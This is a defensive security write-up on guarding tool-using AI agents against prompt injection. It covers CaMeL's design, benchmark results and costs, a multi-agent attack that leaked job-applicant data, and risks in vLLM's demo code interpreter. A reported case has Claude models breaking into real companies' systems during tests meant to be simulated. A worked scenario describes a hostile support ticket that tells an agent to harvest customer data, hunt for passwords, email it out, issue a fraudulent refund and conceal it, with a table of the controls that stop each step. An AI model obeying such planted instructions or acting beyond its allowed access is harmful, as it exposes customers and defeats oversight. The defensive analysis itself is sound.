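*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans actions and one that reads untrusted text.

Suppose the company gives its employees an agent that handles support tickets, and an employee asks it to email the customer in ticket 2291 about the status of their refund.

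1. **Plan.** The planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(2291)
order   = extract_order_number(ticket)
status  = get_refund_status(order)
address = get_account_email(2291)
send_email(address, status)
```

2. **Run.** An interpreter, which accepts only a restricted form of the Python language, runs the program one line at a time. It stores the ticket's text without showing it to the planning model.
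3. **Extract.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns the order number in a fixed format.
4. **Track.** The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The order number inherits the ticket's tag because it came from the ticket. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
5. **Check.** Before each tool runs, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. The email address came from the account record, so the policy allows the message. If the address had come from the ticket, the agent would ask the employee first.

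Hostile text in the ticket can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before anything read the ticket. But the text could still make the second model return another customer's order number. Willison's original design didn't protect against such false values. In CaMeL, the policy can block the lookup of an order that doesn't belong to the ticket's customer, if someone has written that rule.

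### CaMeL's results, costs and critics

CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks into which testers can insert prompt injections. Independent tests support its security more than its usefulness. In a rerun reported by *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defenses overall, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of five models.

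Part of this loss depends on the setup. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's results before it knows what they look like. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the exact result format to every tool's description. The loss is also smaller for stronger models. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two.

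CaMeL also uses more computation. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defense. The increase can be much greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for many possible screens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that output on 17 such tasks rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000.

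Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defense against prompt injection that doesn't rely on more AI. He worries, though, about the effort of writing and maintaining its policies, and about constant approval requests wearing users down if the policies are too strict.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks can succeed when several agents work together, even if every agent runs CaMeL. In their test, one agent read a job-applicant database that contained hidden instructions. A coordinating agent put the results into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the tags on the data. No attack then succeeded in 949 attempts on each of five models.

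CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest. This holds for employees who process tickets, but anyone can open an account with the public support assistant. CaMeL could protect an honest customer from a fake warranty card, but the planning model would treat a dishonest customer's demands as legitimate, so the refund service has to enforce the company's rules.

### A separate zone for tools

Tools need their own zone, the eighth in the company's design, because someone who misleads the model can control what the tools do. If they ran on the inference servers, a flaw in a tool could expose the weights. The application code sends requests to this zone, and each tool can connect only to what it needs, such as the order database or the mail server. The tools send records to the logs zone but can't reach the inference servers, storage buckets or training machines.

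A code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, needs tighter limits than the company's own tools. The support assistant doesn't need a code interpreter, but a company that needs one should run each job in a new virtual machine with no credentials or network connection, copy out the result, and delete the machine.

vLLM includes a demonstration code interpreter that doesn't meet this standard. It runs model-written code in a Docker container that, by default, has no network isolation of its own. The code may therefore be able to reach the host's network, the cloud metadata service and the unprotected PyTorch ports that connect model servers. An attacker who can't reach those services directly could use a prompt injection to make the model write the code. The demonstration tools are off unless an operator starts vLLM with `--tool-server demo`, and the project suggests building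 a stricter sandbox for real services.

Engineers should also run the inference container's isolation tests inside the sandbox, and add tests that try to reach the host and port 8000 on an inference server. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated, but that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

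### A support ticket with hostile instructions

Suppose the employees' ticket agent uses an ordinary tool-calling model instead of CaMeL, and can look up orders, run short programs, send email and request refunds. An attacker submits a ticket about a late delivery. Halfway down, the attacker has inserted instructions, written to resemble an internal policy, to collect other customers' addresses, search the agent's machine for passwords, email everything to an outside account, refund $900 to a new card, and report only that the delivery is late.

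| Attacker's step | Control that stops it |
|---|---|
| Submit the ticket | None, because it is ordinary text within the size limit |
| Make the model obey the paragraph | Instruction-hierarchy training or a classifier, but neither is reliable |
| Look up other customers' orders | The order tool accepts only the customer who submitted the ticket |
| Search for passwords | The sandbox contains no credentials and can't reach the metadata service |
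| Email the results to an outside account | The email tool sends only to the address in the account record |
| Put the results in an image address instead | The employee's screen shows plain text and loads no images |
| Refund $900 to a new card | The refund service pays only to the original card, up to the price of the order |
| Hide what happened | The approval screen and the logs record every tool request |

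With CaMeL, the attack would fail at the second step because the model that plans the actions never receives the paragraph. With the ordinary agent, the attacker might still get an undeserved refund for their own order, because it would pass the refund service's checks. An employee has to catch this by comparing the claim with the delivery record.

Engineers can test the controls from the third row down without fooling a model. They replace the model with a small program that always requests the actions an attacker would want, then confirm that each request fails and appears in the logs. They should repeat the test whenever someone adds a tool or expands an existing tool's access.
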